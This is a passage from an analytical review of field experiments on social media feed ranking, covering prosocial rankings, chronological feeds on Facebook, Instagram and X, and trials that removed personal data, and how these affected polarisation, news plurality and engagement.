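| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
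| All five | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

Two rankings reduced polarisation significantly on their own. Uprank Bridging, which promoted constructive posts without demoting hostile ones, achieved less than the ranking that did both, but the difference was well within the margin of error. This result therefore doesn't show that promoting constructive posts works only if the feed also demotes hostile ones. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges that the experiment was too small to tell the rankings apart.

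The researchers found no effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence and beliefs about how much opponents support it. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

News knowledge did not improve either, even among people who received extra news. Each survey asked participants which of five recent headlines were true. The estimated effect for the Add News group was slightly negative (−0.089), with a margin of error that includes an improvement of at most about 0.04 standard deviations. Across all five rankings, knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations among people who were not Democrats. This was one of 24 such subgroup comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

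Add News is the ranking most relevant to plurality because it drew on a pool in which a quarter of posts came from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones. It then matched stories to each person's interests and did not enforce that balance, so a reader could have received stories mostly from left-leaning outlets or mostly from right-leaning ones. When the team announced its results, it had not yet analysed the text of the 196 million items that participants saw.

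A platform that adopted Add News for everyone would also give the same 95 outlets up to 15% of each feed. The list required high ratings from both NewsGuard and a similar service, Ad Fontes, so a small local paper that neither had rated would gain nothing. Individual diversity might rise while aggregate diversity fell. The ranking also used a record of what each person had recently seen to choose relevant stories, so strict limits on personal data would rule out this version of the ranking.

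### Whether companies would lose time on the platform

Platforms earn money from attention, so they have a reason to reject any ranking that drives people away. In the pooled results, participants spent about 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X, changes large enough to matter to a company. The changes were small in minutes per day (0.37 less on Facebook, 0.20 less on Reddit and 0.32 more on X) because participants used these sites little on their computers.

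In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford points out that use fell on two of the three platforms, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle of less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". He speculates that X had become so infuriating that its users found the new rankings a relief. The researchers say they don't know why X was different.

There is also an unexplained discrepancy in the pooled time figures. The paper describes them as covering all five rankings, but they are almost identical, to the third decimal place, to the figures for the two Jigsaw rankings combined. A simple average of the five separate estimates would give an increase of only 0.13 minutes on X and a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook. The results for individual rankings are therefore safer to rely on.

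Those results do not show a strict trade-off between reducing polarisation and keeping people on the platforms. The two rankings that significantly reduced polarisation reduced total time across the three platforms by only 0.06 and 0.03 minutes a day. Diverse Approval reduced total time by 0.30 minutes a day and had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. Given the margins of error, either of the two successful rankings could still have reduced total time by about 4%. The extension also measured only computer use, so it could not detect people switching to their phones.

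The evidence from X alone is mixed on whether less hostile feeds reduce engagement. In their 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version published in *Science*, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. In the earlier analysis, political posts attracted more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile posts attracted no more than other political posts. If that is right, a platform could demote partisan hostility without losing the extra engagement that political posts attract.

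Time on the platform is also a poor measure of whether people were better off. Participants in the Challenge reported slightly worse experiences on average, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news or unwelcome ideas may have put people off, or that these rankings displaced posts people valued. The second explanation fits Challenging Stereotypes better than Add News, which did not remove anything. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation about as much as Add News did, with no detectable harm to people's experience, so it is the more promising of the two for a company.

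### How secure the result is

More than 255,000 people started the Challenge's screening survey, and about 17,000 installed the extension. Of these, 9,386 counted as participants because they kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. According to Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, advertising for volunteers cost $50–90 per installation instead of the budgeted $20, so the team turned to market research firms.

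Everyone kept the normal ranking for at least 14 days, so people who left in the first week could not have been reacting to a new one. Their leaving limits how widely the findings apply but does not bias the comparison between groups. Later losses are more worrying. Only 53% of participants answered at least one of the two follow-up surveys, and 3,739 completed the last one. Response rates were almost the same in the new-ranking groups as in the control group, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have dropped out of each.

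The description "six months" can also mislead, because people had received only about three to four months of treatment by the last survey in mid-January. Two rankings began on 6 September. The other three began in early October but didn't reach Facebook until 21 October. The published estimate averages the last survey with the one before the election, which had more responses and came when some people had received only about three weeks of treatment, or about one week on Facebook. This average can't show whether the effect grew or faded between the two surveys, so the researchers' belief that they measured a settled, long-run effect remains a guess.

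Of the participants, 62% identified as Democrats or leaned Democratic. This does not seem to have driven the main result, because the estimated reduction was about the same among everyone else. The result may depend more on participants who had used X before the treatment. Without them, the estimated effect falls to 0.015 standard deviations and is no longer significant, although the smaller sample also makes the estimate less precise.

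Pooling the five rankings made the experiment more sensitive, and committing to this in advance prevented the team from choosing the most flattering combination afterwards. The pooled figure indicates whether rankings designed by informed researchers tend to help, but a platform can't install an average of five algorithms, so it needs to know whether a particular one helps.

The individual estimates are probably too optimistic. A single ranking had to reduce polarisation by about 0.033 standard deviations to count as significant, more than the average effect of all five. When a study has trouble detecting small effects, the estimates that reach significance tend to be inflated by chance. The study also had ten primary outcomes, and under a strict correction for that many tests, the pooled fall in polarisation would no longer be significant, though the worsening of people's experience still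 would be. Such a correction may be too severe for an outcome that four of the five rankings were designed to change, and all five estimates pointed the same way. The finding is credible, but one more large trial could overturn it.

### Changing the mix of news

Some trials reduce polarisation and others don't. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, argued that this is because changing how much people see from each side often does little, whereas targeting hostility has a measurable effect. The main evidence for the first claim is *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, a 2023 study by Nyhan and colleagues, who worked with Meta. During the 2020 election campaign, they cut people's exposure to like-minded sources by about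 a third and found no change in polarisation or other political attitudes.

Add News does not fit this explanation, since it left hostile posts alone. An earlier experiment, Levy's *Social media, news consumption, and polarization* (2021), does not fit it either. In that experiment, Facebook users could subscribe to outlets from the opposing side. Stray and colleagues put the experiment's effect at 0.96 points on the thermometer, or 0.03 standard deviations. Levy found that people's feelings towards the other party improved but their opinions on political issues did not. He also found that Facebook was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets, even when they had subscribed to them.

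Adding news from the other side may have an effect that removing news from one's own side does not. If a platform demotes a like-minded post, its replacement may be a recipe or a holiday photograph, which teaches the person nothing new about their opponents. The experiments may also conflict less than they appear to, because a trial that finds no effect may have missed one as small as 0.03 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need about 17,000 people in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably, though researchers need fewer if they adjust for participants' earlier answers.

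In *Nudging the recommendation algorithm increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Haroon and colleagues (2023) changed the recommender's input data but not its objective. Their software played videos from a balanced set of news channels in the background, so that YouTube's recommender treated the user as someone who watched them. People then watched more news from a wider range of sources, but their affective polarisation did not detectably change. Plurality and polarisation also responded differently on Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform. A regulator concerned only with plurality might count the YouTube experiment a success.

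### Would the effect grow if a whole platform changed?

All these effects are small compared with those of other methods. *Why depolarization is hard*, a 2025 review by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, found that many attempts to reduce partisan dislike had improved thermometer scores by an average of 5.4 points. Most were one-off exercises, such as watching an advert or taking a quiz, and Holliday and colleagues doubted that the effects would last or that anyone could deliver the exercises to millions of people. A ranking, by contrast, reaches every user for as long as the platform keeps it, but nobody has measured how long its effect lasts after people go back to their old feeds.

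Both research teams compare their results with the rise of polarisation in the United States, where the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year. At that rate, 1.5 points equals two and a half years of growth. This sounds impressive mainly because the yearly change is so small. A change of 1.5 points is less than 4% of the gap that the Challenge's participants reported.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team expects a bigger effect if a platform adopts one of its rankings, partly because the change would then reach phones. This is reasonable, but a comparison with the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues gives no support for assuming that the effect grows in proportion to exposure. If it did, changing the feed on both devices would double the effect from 1.5 points to three for someone who does half their scrolling on a computer. Participants in the Challenge spent only about eight and a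 half minutes a day on the three sites in their browsers, compared with an average of 44 minutes on X in the Piccardi experiment. Exposure was about five times as high, but the effect was nowhere near five times as large. The studies differ too much in length and measurement for this to settle the matter.

The team also expects people who become less polarised to share less divisive posts, which would improve their friends' feeds. A field experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, offers some evidence on this. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second showed them in chronological order.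 The third demoted toxic posts and extremely frequent posters, and promoted constructive posts.

The engagement feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). It also made people think their network was more hostile to the other party. The redesigned feed reduced exposure to toxic posts compared with the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. But the engagement feed had no significant effect on what participants posted, liked or shared. If a large difference in what people see does not change what they share within two months, the redesigned feed's benefits will not spread from friend to friend in that time. They might spread over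 several years, or through changes in sharing too small for this experiment to detect.

The remaining argument is that creators would write more constructively if doing so won them an audience, though they might instead learn to game the software. An experiment on a few thousand people can't test this, because it is too small to give creators a reason to do either.

The average effect could also be smaller across all of a platform's users than among the volunteers, even with phones included. Piccardi and colleagues recruited during an election campaign and took only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and the average share was far higher. Someone who mostly sees recipes has few hostile posts for a new ranking to move.

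A better test would give a new ranking to whole communities of people who mostly follow each other and keep the old one in similar communities. Friends' posts and local creators could then change along with the feed. Only a platform could easily run this on a large scale. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a project in which researchers and Meta employees make Facebook's ranking respond to users' feedback for several months, but only for volunteers. Members of the Challenge team are meanwhile building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will let Bluesky users select prosocial feeds. It could show how many people want such a feed and keep using it, but it can't show what would happen if everyone had one, because its users will have chosen it.

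## Field experiments that replaced ranking with a chronological feed

Unlike the redesigned rankings tested on Facebook, X and Reddit, a chronological feed does not need software to judge posts. Researchers have tested it more than any other feed that works without behavioural data, most notably on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and on X in 2023.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned American users to their usual feed or to one that showed the newest posts first. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and, according to Columbia Journalism Review, included more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. In *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Iyer (2023) explains that participants joined through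 survey invitations at the top of their feeds.

Meta, which owns both platforms, funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, according to University College Dublin. The academic lead authors had the final say over the writing. Michael Wagner, a professor whom the project appointed as its independent observer, called the research rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

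The chronological feed changed what people saw, especially on Facebook. The table uses figures from the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, and the chronological shares are calculated from the percentage changes reported there.

| Share of the feed | Facebook, usual | Facebook, chronological | Instagram, usual | Instagram, chronological |
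|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Facebook's usual ranking therefore showed people more incivility than a chronological feed, but less politics and much less from untrustworthy sources. The chronological feed reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other political side from 20.7% to 18.7%. People instead saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Someone who wants less one-sided feeds might welcome that change, even though it did not show people more of their opponents' views. Bhadani and colleagues had found that outlets with mixed audiences tend to be more trustworthy, but the larger share from such sources did not make the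 feed as a whole more reliable.

People given the chronological feed also used the platforms less. On Facebook, they spent about a fifth less time per day than people with the usual feed (37% more than the average American user, compared with 73% more). Some of that time went to other platforms. Iyer reports increases of 36% in time on TikTok and 20% on YouTube, which both rank videos by predicted behaviour. The trial therefore partly measured a move from one company's profiling to another's.

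Guess and colleagues had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation and political knowledge. They found no significant change in political knowledge, disagreement on issues or dislike of the other party (affective polarisation). The experiment was large enough to detect changes in affective polarisation of about 0.032 standard deviations, but even a trial this large could easily have missed an effect as small as the average one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The researchers measured attitudes at the end of the three months and also, on average, about halfway through.

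One explanation for the null result is that three months is too short. Another is that participants' friends kept their usual feeds. If Facebook's ranking showed a friend an angry post and the friend reshared it, the post could appear in a participant's chronological feed. The changes may also have cancelled out, with less incivility making people a little warmer towards their opponents and more untrustworthy political content making them a little colder.

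### A feed without reshares

In a companion trial, reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) kept Facebook's personalised ranking but removed everything that friends, groups and pages had reshared, again for three months. Participants saw less than half as much political news and 31% less content from untrustworthy sources. Their time on Facebook fell only slightly, from 73% to 64% above the national average.

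Participants whose feeds had no reshares knew less about the news, though the researchers are unsure whether this would hold for all users. Guess explained that most political news on Facebook arrives through reshares, and that more of it comes from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones. Removing reshares reduced news from both kinds of source but had no significant effect on polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues also found no significant effect on polarisation in the project's third trial, which reduced posts from like-minded sources.

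Untrustworthy content fell in the trial that kept profiling and rose in the one that removed it. Facebook could evidently show people less untrustworthy content without using less personal data.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (September 2024) that the "usual" feed had changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to its ranking, which it called "break-glass" measures, to make untrustworthy news sources less visible. The 2023 paper on the chronological feed did not report them. Using a separate set of Meta's data on news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% after the election.

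The chronological feed raised the share of untrustworthy content on Facebook by 69%, from 2.6% to 4.4%, but a rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes could account for part of this increase. If they lowered the usual feed's share by 24% throughout the trial, that share would have been about 3.4% without them, and the increase only 28%. The drop began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the 13-week trial, and allowing for that gives an increase of about 46%.

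Both figures assume that the emergency changes caused the whole drop and did not affect the chronological feed. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge of false election stories may have hidden part of the changes' effect. Still, on these numbers, the dispute is more about how large the increase was than about whether there was one.

*Science* published the objection with a reply from the original researchers and an editorial. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the ranking changes publicly but that the research team had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been open about the changes. The researchers had warned in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That was a fair caution about applying the findings elsewhere, but readers would not have learned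 from it that the comparison feed changed partway through.

The null result on attitudes is harder to interpret for the same reason. For roughly half of the trial, the comparison group had an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking, so the trial is weak evidence about how a chronological feed compares with Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month.

The dispute also gives some evidence for changing the ranking objective. If Bagchi and colleagues are right about the cause, Meta reduced the reach of untrustworthy news across a whole platform by giving more weight to source quality, which requires data about outlets, not readers. Bagchi and colleagues suggest keeping such measures in place outside election periods. Some Facebook employees have said that the company dropped them to protect its growth.

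### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook and Instagram trial tested what happens when people leave a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. In 2023, X users could choose between "For you", the ranked feed, and "Following", the chronological one, so the researchers did not need the company's help to run the experiment. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

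About 3,760 of them had been using the ranked feed beforehand and 1,200 the chronological one. Roughly half of each group had to switch feeds, and the rest kept the one they had. The table shows the effect of switching compared with staying, in standard deviations. Asterisks mark effects significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140* | −0.055 |
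| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111* | +0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.083* | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123* | +0.007 |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.124* | +0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | −0.004 | +0.002 |

Among people who began on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched the algorithm on thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. The 95% range for the effect on the combined index is 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be fairly small or nearly twice the estimate.

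Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions to the left by a similar amount, as it should have if the algorithm's influence were easy to undo. That comparison included more people, so its estimate is more precise. The reported figures imply a 95% range of about −0.03 to +0.06, which excludes a reversal anywhere near 0.12. The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off is also unlikely to be due to chance.

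Opinions shifted, but there was no detectable change in dislike between the parties. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties change less easily than views on current events. The shift seems to have been mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. If Democrats' views stayed the same while other users' views moved right, X's algorithm would have increased policy polarisation but not affective polarisation.

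### What the algorithm added and removed

The researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the ranked one. Political activists' share rose from 21% in the chronological feed to 27% in the ranked one, and entertainment accounts' share rose from 42% to 52%. Conservative posts rose from about 15% to 17%, while liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%.

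The loss of news posts may be the more important finding for plurality, because people saw more from both liberal and conservative news outlets when they switched the algorithm off. However, a count of posts does not show how many different outlets people saw or whether those outlets were any good.

A chronological feed may also make attention less concentrated. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated one and found that engagement spread more evenly across the prominent accounts users already followed. Engagement fell on average, but rose in about a third of the simulated months. Larooij and Törnberg had earlier found a similar effect on attention on their simulated platform.

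X's algorithm could have favoured conservatives without being designed to. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Quattrociocchi argued that the system promotes whatever draws the most engagement, which in this setting happened to be more conservative content. In another setting, the same objective could favour the left. The trial predates Musk's endorsement of Trump and the Grok-based ranking that X published in 2026, so its estimates may not describe the current feed.

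Facebook's algorithm showed people less political content than a chronological feed did, while X's showed them more. Replacing ranking with a chronological feed is therefore a different treatment on each platform, and there is no reason to expect it to have one general effect.

### Do followed accounts explain the asymmetry?

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm has a lasting influence because it introduces people to accounts they then follow. For example, someone might see a post in "For you" by a conservative activist they have never heard of and follow the activist. If they later go back to "Following", they will still see the activist's posts. Switching the algorithm off would then change little for people who had used it for years, because it had already influenced which accounts they follow.

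Several findings fit this explanation. The researchers collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account at the end of the experiment, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. The effect was strongest for accounts run by conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change whom people followed.

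The new accounts also altered the chronological feed. The extension recorded what participants would have seen in "Following", even if they were using "For you". After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. No such difference existed before the experiment.

People who switched to the ranked feed also ended up with opinions much like those of its long-standing users. Hostility towards Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 33% among those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 41% among both those who switched and long-standing users of the ranked feed. These results are consistent with the algorithm shifting people's views within weeks and the shift lasting. But long-standing users had chosen their feed, so the match could be a coincidence.

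The evidence is weaker than the combined sample size suggests. The result for conservative accounts compares two groups of about 280 people, so the difference of 3.7 percentage points is roughly ten people. That seems too few to sustain an average change of opinion across the whole group, unless people who already followed some conservative accounts also followed more of them. The recordings of people's feeds also come from a small set of volunteers, 599 at the end of the trial.

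The experiment also never switched the same people onto the algorithm and then off it. Its account of persistence combines results from people who started using the algorithm with results from a different group who stopped. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might explain it. Opinions could also persist even if the follow list had no effect, because people who have changed their minds rarely change them back.

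A further trial could separate these explanations. Researchers would switch users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks, then switch them all back and remove the newly followed accounts for a random half. If only that half returned to their earlier views, the follow list would be the cause. If neither half did, persuasion alone would be enough to explain the result.

### Why this is not a clean test of restricting data

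A chronological feed changes several things at once, so neither trial isolates the effect of restricting data. The rise in untrustworthy content on Facebook suggests that the chronological feed may also have removed safeguards there. The table lists some feeds that would help to separate the effects of these changes.

| Feed | Behavioural profile | Engagement objective | Posts from strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
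| Usual ranked feed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same formula, using the average user's predicted reactions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usual ranking of followed accounts only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average predicted reactions, followed accounts only | No | Yes | No |
| Chronological feed | No | No | No |

The trials compared the usual feed with a chronological one, which differs from it in more than whether it uses each user's profile. Any difference in results therefore cannot be attributed to the profile alone. Comparing the usual feed with one ranked on average reactions across users would isolate the profile's effect.

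In the example of the two posts about the new tax, withholding the reader's history of replies put the calm post first. A chronological feed would instead put the newer post first, and it would show neither post if the reader didn't follow either author.

A chronological feed also gives accounts space in proportion to how often they post. A news outlet that posts 40 times a day has 40 times as many chances to appear as a friend who posts once. This could account for much of the extra news in X's chronological feed. If so, a ranked feed that merely stopped profiling people would not reproduce that increase.

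Removing only the profile could still change affective polarisation, even though removing everything at once with a chronological feed did not, because the effects of the different changes may have offset each other. On Facebook, incivility fell while untrustworthy content rose. A restriction on data might do better than a chronological feed if it kept the safeguards, or worse if it kept an objective that rewards angry replies.

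The trials are much stronger evidence, but only about what happens when established users move to a chronological feed. A law making such feeds the default would create roughly this situation at first, before publishers and politicians adapted.

Gauthier's results also raise a problem for rules that ban profiling but allow the use of follow lists, which they treat as the person's own choice. If an algorithm suggested many of the accounts, the list carries the influence of the old profile into the new feed, even after the platform has deleted every record of clicks and viewing time. Restricting data should then have a greater effect on people who have just joined a platform than on those who have used it for years. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning new accounts to a feed with or without behavioural data from the first day.

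## Experiments that removed or reduced personal data

A cleaner test than a chronological feed would keep the recommender and its objective and remove only some of the personal data. Four field trials come close, in an online shop, on a news site, in a podcast app and on TikTok. A change to Reddit's app is a fifth case. None of the five measured polarisation. Most measured some kind of diversity, but usually of products or topics rather than opinions.

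### Alibaba's home page without shoppers' histories

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, simulated a ban on using personal data in a trial with 555,800 shoppers on Alibaba, China's largest online retail platform. According to a USC Marshall summary of the same title (2023), half of them kept the usual home page, which drew on their demographics and their history of browsing, clicks and purchases, while the other half saw a home page that used only data about products and merchants.

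Without personal data, the number of different products on the home page fell from 4 million to about 280,000, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches. A thousand products from leading brands filled 90% of the places. On average, each appeared about 2,500 times as often as each of the others.

Shoppers were much less interested in what they saw. The share of recommendations they clicked on fell by 75%, and sellers lost views and sales:

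| Sellers | Page views | Value of sales |
|---|---|---|
| All | −33.6% | −81.1% |
| Leading | −27% | −79% |
| Small and medium-sized | −54% | −90% |

If the two groups in the table cover all sellers, small and medium-sized sellers' share of sales fell from about a fifth to about a tenth, while large merchants' share rose. But large merchants' sales still fell by 79%, which is hard to reconcile with USC Marshall's description of them as not significantly affected.

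The drop in sales probably refers to purchases that began on the home page. The falls in page views and click rate would together leave about 16% of the original clicks, close to the 19% of sales that remained. People who wanted a particular item could presumably still search for it.

The trial measured the diversity of goods across the whole shop. A recommender without data about the individual user has to rely on what most people want, so popular items fill nearly every place. If the same thing happened in a news app, a few large outlets would dominate everyone's feed, and small or regional ones would lose most of their readers. That would be a serious loss of plurality even if each reader saw a reasonable mix.

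Losing personal data may harm news recommendations less than shopping recommendations, because a story about a new tax interests far more people than any one phone case. A company under a permanent ban would also have time to redesign its home page, for example by rotating products or asking shoppers what they are looking for. Three of the paper's five authors worked at Alibaba, which has an interest in showing that such a ban would be expensive. Random assignment still makes the measured falls credible, but they are better evidence of what happens when a platform switches off the data than of how a shop designed to work without the data would perform.

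### An editor and an algorithm on a news homepage

The trial most relevant to news took place on one of Germany's largest news sites, which has over 20 million visitors a month. Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, report that an editor normally arranged about 80 articles on the homepage in the same order for everyone. From December 2017 to May 2018, each visit was randomly assigned either this version or one in which an algorithm filled the fourth position with an article from further down the page. The algorithm used the visitor's past clicks and other readers' current clicks to estimate which category of news the visitor was most likely to click on. For new visitors, it had only other readers' clicks.

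In comparisons between visits by the same people, the algorithm's choice got about 4% more clicks than the editor's. Its advantage depended on how much data it had on the reader. The editor did better for people with up to three earlier visits. The algorithm moved ahead at about five visits, and at 50 it got 18.5% more clicks. More history beyond that made little difference.

The first few visits mattered less for people with ordinary tastes. With no reading history, the algorithm did as well as the editor for people whose reading was close to the average, but worse for people with unusual tastes. On Alibaba, too, niche sellers lost the most. Removing personal data seems to do the most harm where someone's interests differ from the majority's.

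For six days in January 2018, a programming error stopped the algorithm from loading new personal data, so it had to use December's. Clicks on its choices fell to 11% below clicks on the editor's, and the problem got worse each day, though less so for readers with a long history. The editor's version ran on the same days, so the New Year holiday cannot explain the difference. A law that made the site delete old clicks might therefore do the site little harm, but a ban on collecting new ones could quickly make its personalised choices worse than no personalisation.

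Claussen and colleagues also measured the variety of topics each person read, using an economists' index of market concentration that adds up the squares of each topic's percentage share of a person's clicks. Someone who clicks only on sport scores 10,000 (100²), and someone who splits their clicks evenly between sport and politics scores 5,000 (50² + 50²). The average in the trial was about 7,500, and the algorithm raised concentration in the fourth place by 6%. For a reader with only two topics, this would be like moving from an 85/15 split to an 88/12 split.

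Concentration hardly changed for people with few visits, whose recommendations relied on other readers' behaviour, but it rose as the algorithm learned more about a person. This suggests that the personal data caused the narrowing, and that removing the data would give each reader a somewhat wider range of topics. However, the researchers did not assign the number of visits, and people who visit a news site every day differ from those who rarely do. The fourth article received only about 3% of the site's clicks, so the effect on anyone's overall news reading was probably small.

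The categories were subjects such as politics, sport and finance. A reader who moved from three conservative columns on migration to one column, a football report and an article on share prices would count as reading more varied news without having met another opinion. The paper links the appeal of personalised recommendations to extreme political views, but the link is based on how people's states voted, and the researchers had no data on individual readers' beliefs.

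The abstract of the published version, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), focuses on clicks and omits the finding on variety. It estimates that the best combination of editor and algorithm could increase clicks by up to 13%. The earlier version estimated that automating the whole homepage would be worth about $18,000 a month, before paying for a data scientist. That figure assumes that the gain measured in one place on the homepage would apply everywhere on it. If it is even roughly right, a news site would lose much less money by giving up personalisation than Alibaba would.

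### Popular podcasts and personal ones

A trial on Spotify measured both concentration across the whole platform, as the Alibaba trial had, and each person's range, as the German one had. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, each saw a row of ten suggested podcasts. About half got suggestions based on their music history and demographics. The rest got the podcasts most popular among people of their age group, gender and country, so their version used some personal data but no listening history.

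People with the personalised row played 29% more podcasts, entirely because more of them tried one. To measure the range of each person's listening, Holtz and colleagues used Shannon entropy:

entropy = − sum of (share of listening in a category × natural logarithm of that share)

Entropy is 0 for someone who listens to one category, 0.69 for an even split between two and 1.39 for an even split between four. Among people who would have listened in either version, personalisation lowered entropy by about 11%. But it also made listeners less like each other and spread their attention over more shows. A score for the differences between listeners rose from 0.710 to 0.753, and the Gini coefficient for the top 1,000 podcasts was 0.642 with the personalised row and 0.692 with the popular one.

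Taking away the music history led each listener to hear a wider mix of categories, but it also made listeners as a group more alike and more dependent on a few popular shows. Both supporters and opponents of restricting data could therefore cite the trial. The earlier example of two readers and four outlets shows the same pattern.

Some of the fall in entropy, the measure of individual range, may mean only that the personalised row favoured shows with fewer category labels. Creators can give a podcast several labels, and the researchers divided each play equally among them. "News & Politics" was also just one of 13 categories, so a left-wing and a right-wing talk show counted as the same category.

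The effects shrank quickly when the trial ended, unlike the change in follow lists that Gauthier and colleagues found on X. But Spotify showed podcasts less prominently in the following weeks, so a lasting difference had fewer chances to appear.

### A shared news feed on Reddit

A natural experiment on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities, provides evidence on political range. In June 2018 Reddit added a News tab to its iPhone app but not to its Android app. The tab showed everyone the same popular posts from a chosen list of communities. *News Feeds and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2022) compared about 19,000 iPhone users with about 18,000 Android users before and after the change. Because phones were not assigned at random, the comparison assumes that the two groups' habits would have changed in the same way without the tab. Their earlier trends were mostly similar.

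Moehring sorted news publishers into five groups, from strongly left to strongly right, and measured how evenly each person's comments were spread across articles from these groups. Entropy, the measure of this spread, rose by 8.2%. He concludes that feeds without personalisation can be an important tool against filter bubbles.

The tab also made people comment more, and that alone can raise entropy. On Spotify, personalisation lowered entropy among those who would have listened anyway, but raised the average for all users by 21%, because people who played nothing scored zero and more people played something. The Reddit result may partly reflect a similar effect. Commenting increased most for strongly left-wing and middle-of-the-road publishers, and did not increase significantly for conservative ones.

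Even without that problem, the trial would not show what happens when a platform removes personal data, because Reddit kept its existing feeds and added another, drawn from 54 communities that met its standards for moderation and accurate headlines. This is closer to offering a non-personalised feed alongside a personalised one than to banning profiling. Moehring could see only comments, so the results leave out anyone who read widely but never commented.

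The tone of discussion may also have worsened. The share of iPhone users who commented in the politics communities each month rose by about 20%, but the share who wrote a comment there that got more downvotes than upvotes rose by 36%. A popular feed can bring in people who have no ties to a community and don't know or care about its rules. But downvotes are a poor measure of hostility, because people also use them to punish opinions they dislike.

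### A week with a less personal TikTok

TikTok relies on behavioural data more than most platforms, because much of what it shows comes from accounts the user has never followed. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), researchers at the University of Amsterdam asked 88 users to spend one week on their normal feed and the next on a less personalised one. They collected screenshots of the app's usage records and sent participants a daily survey. In the second week, people opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it and enjoyed it less, but felt more in control of their use.

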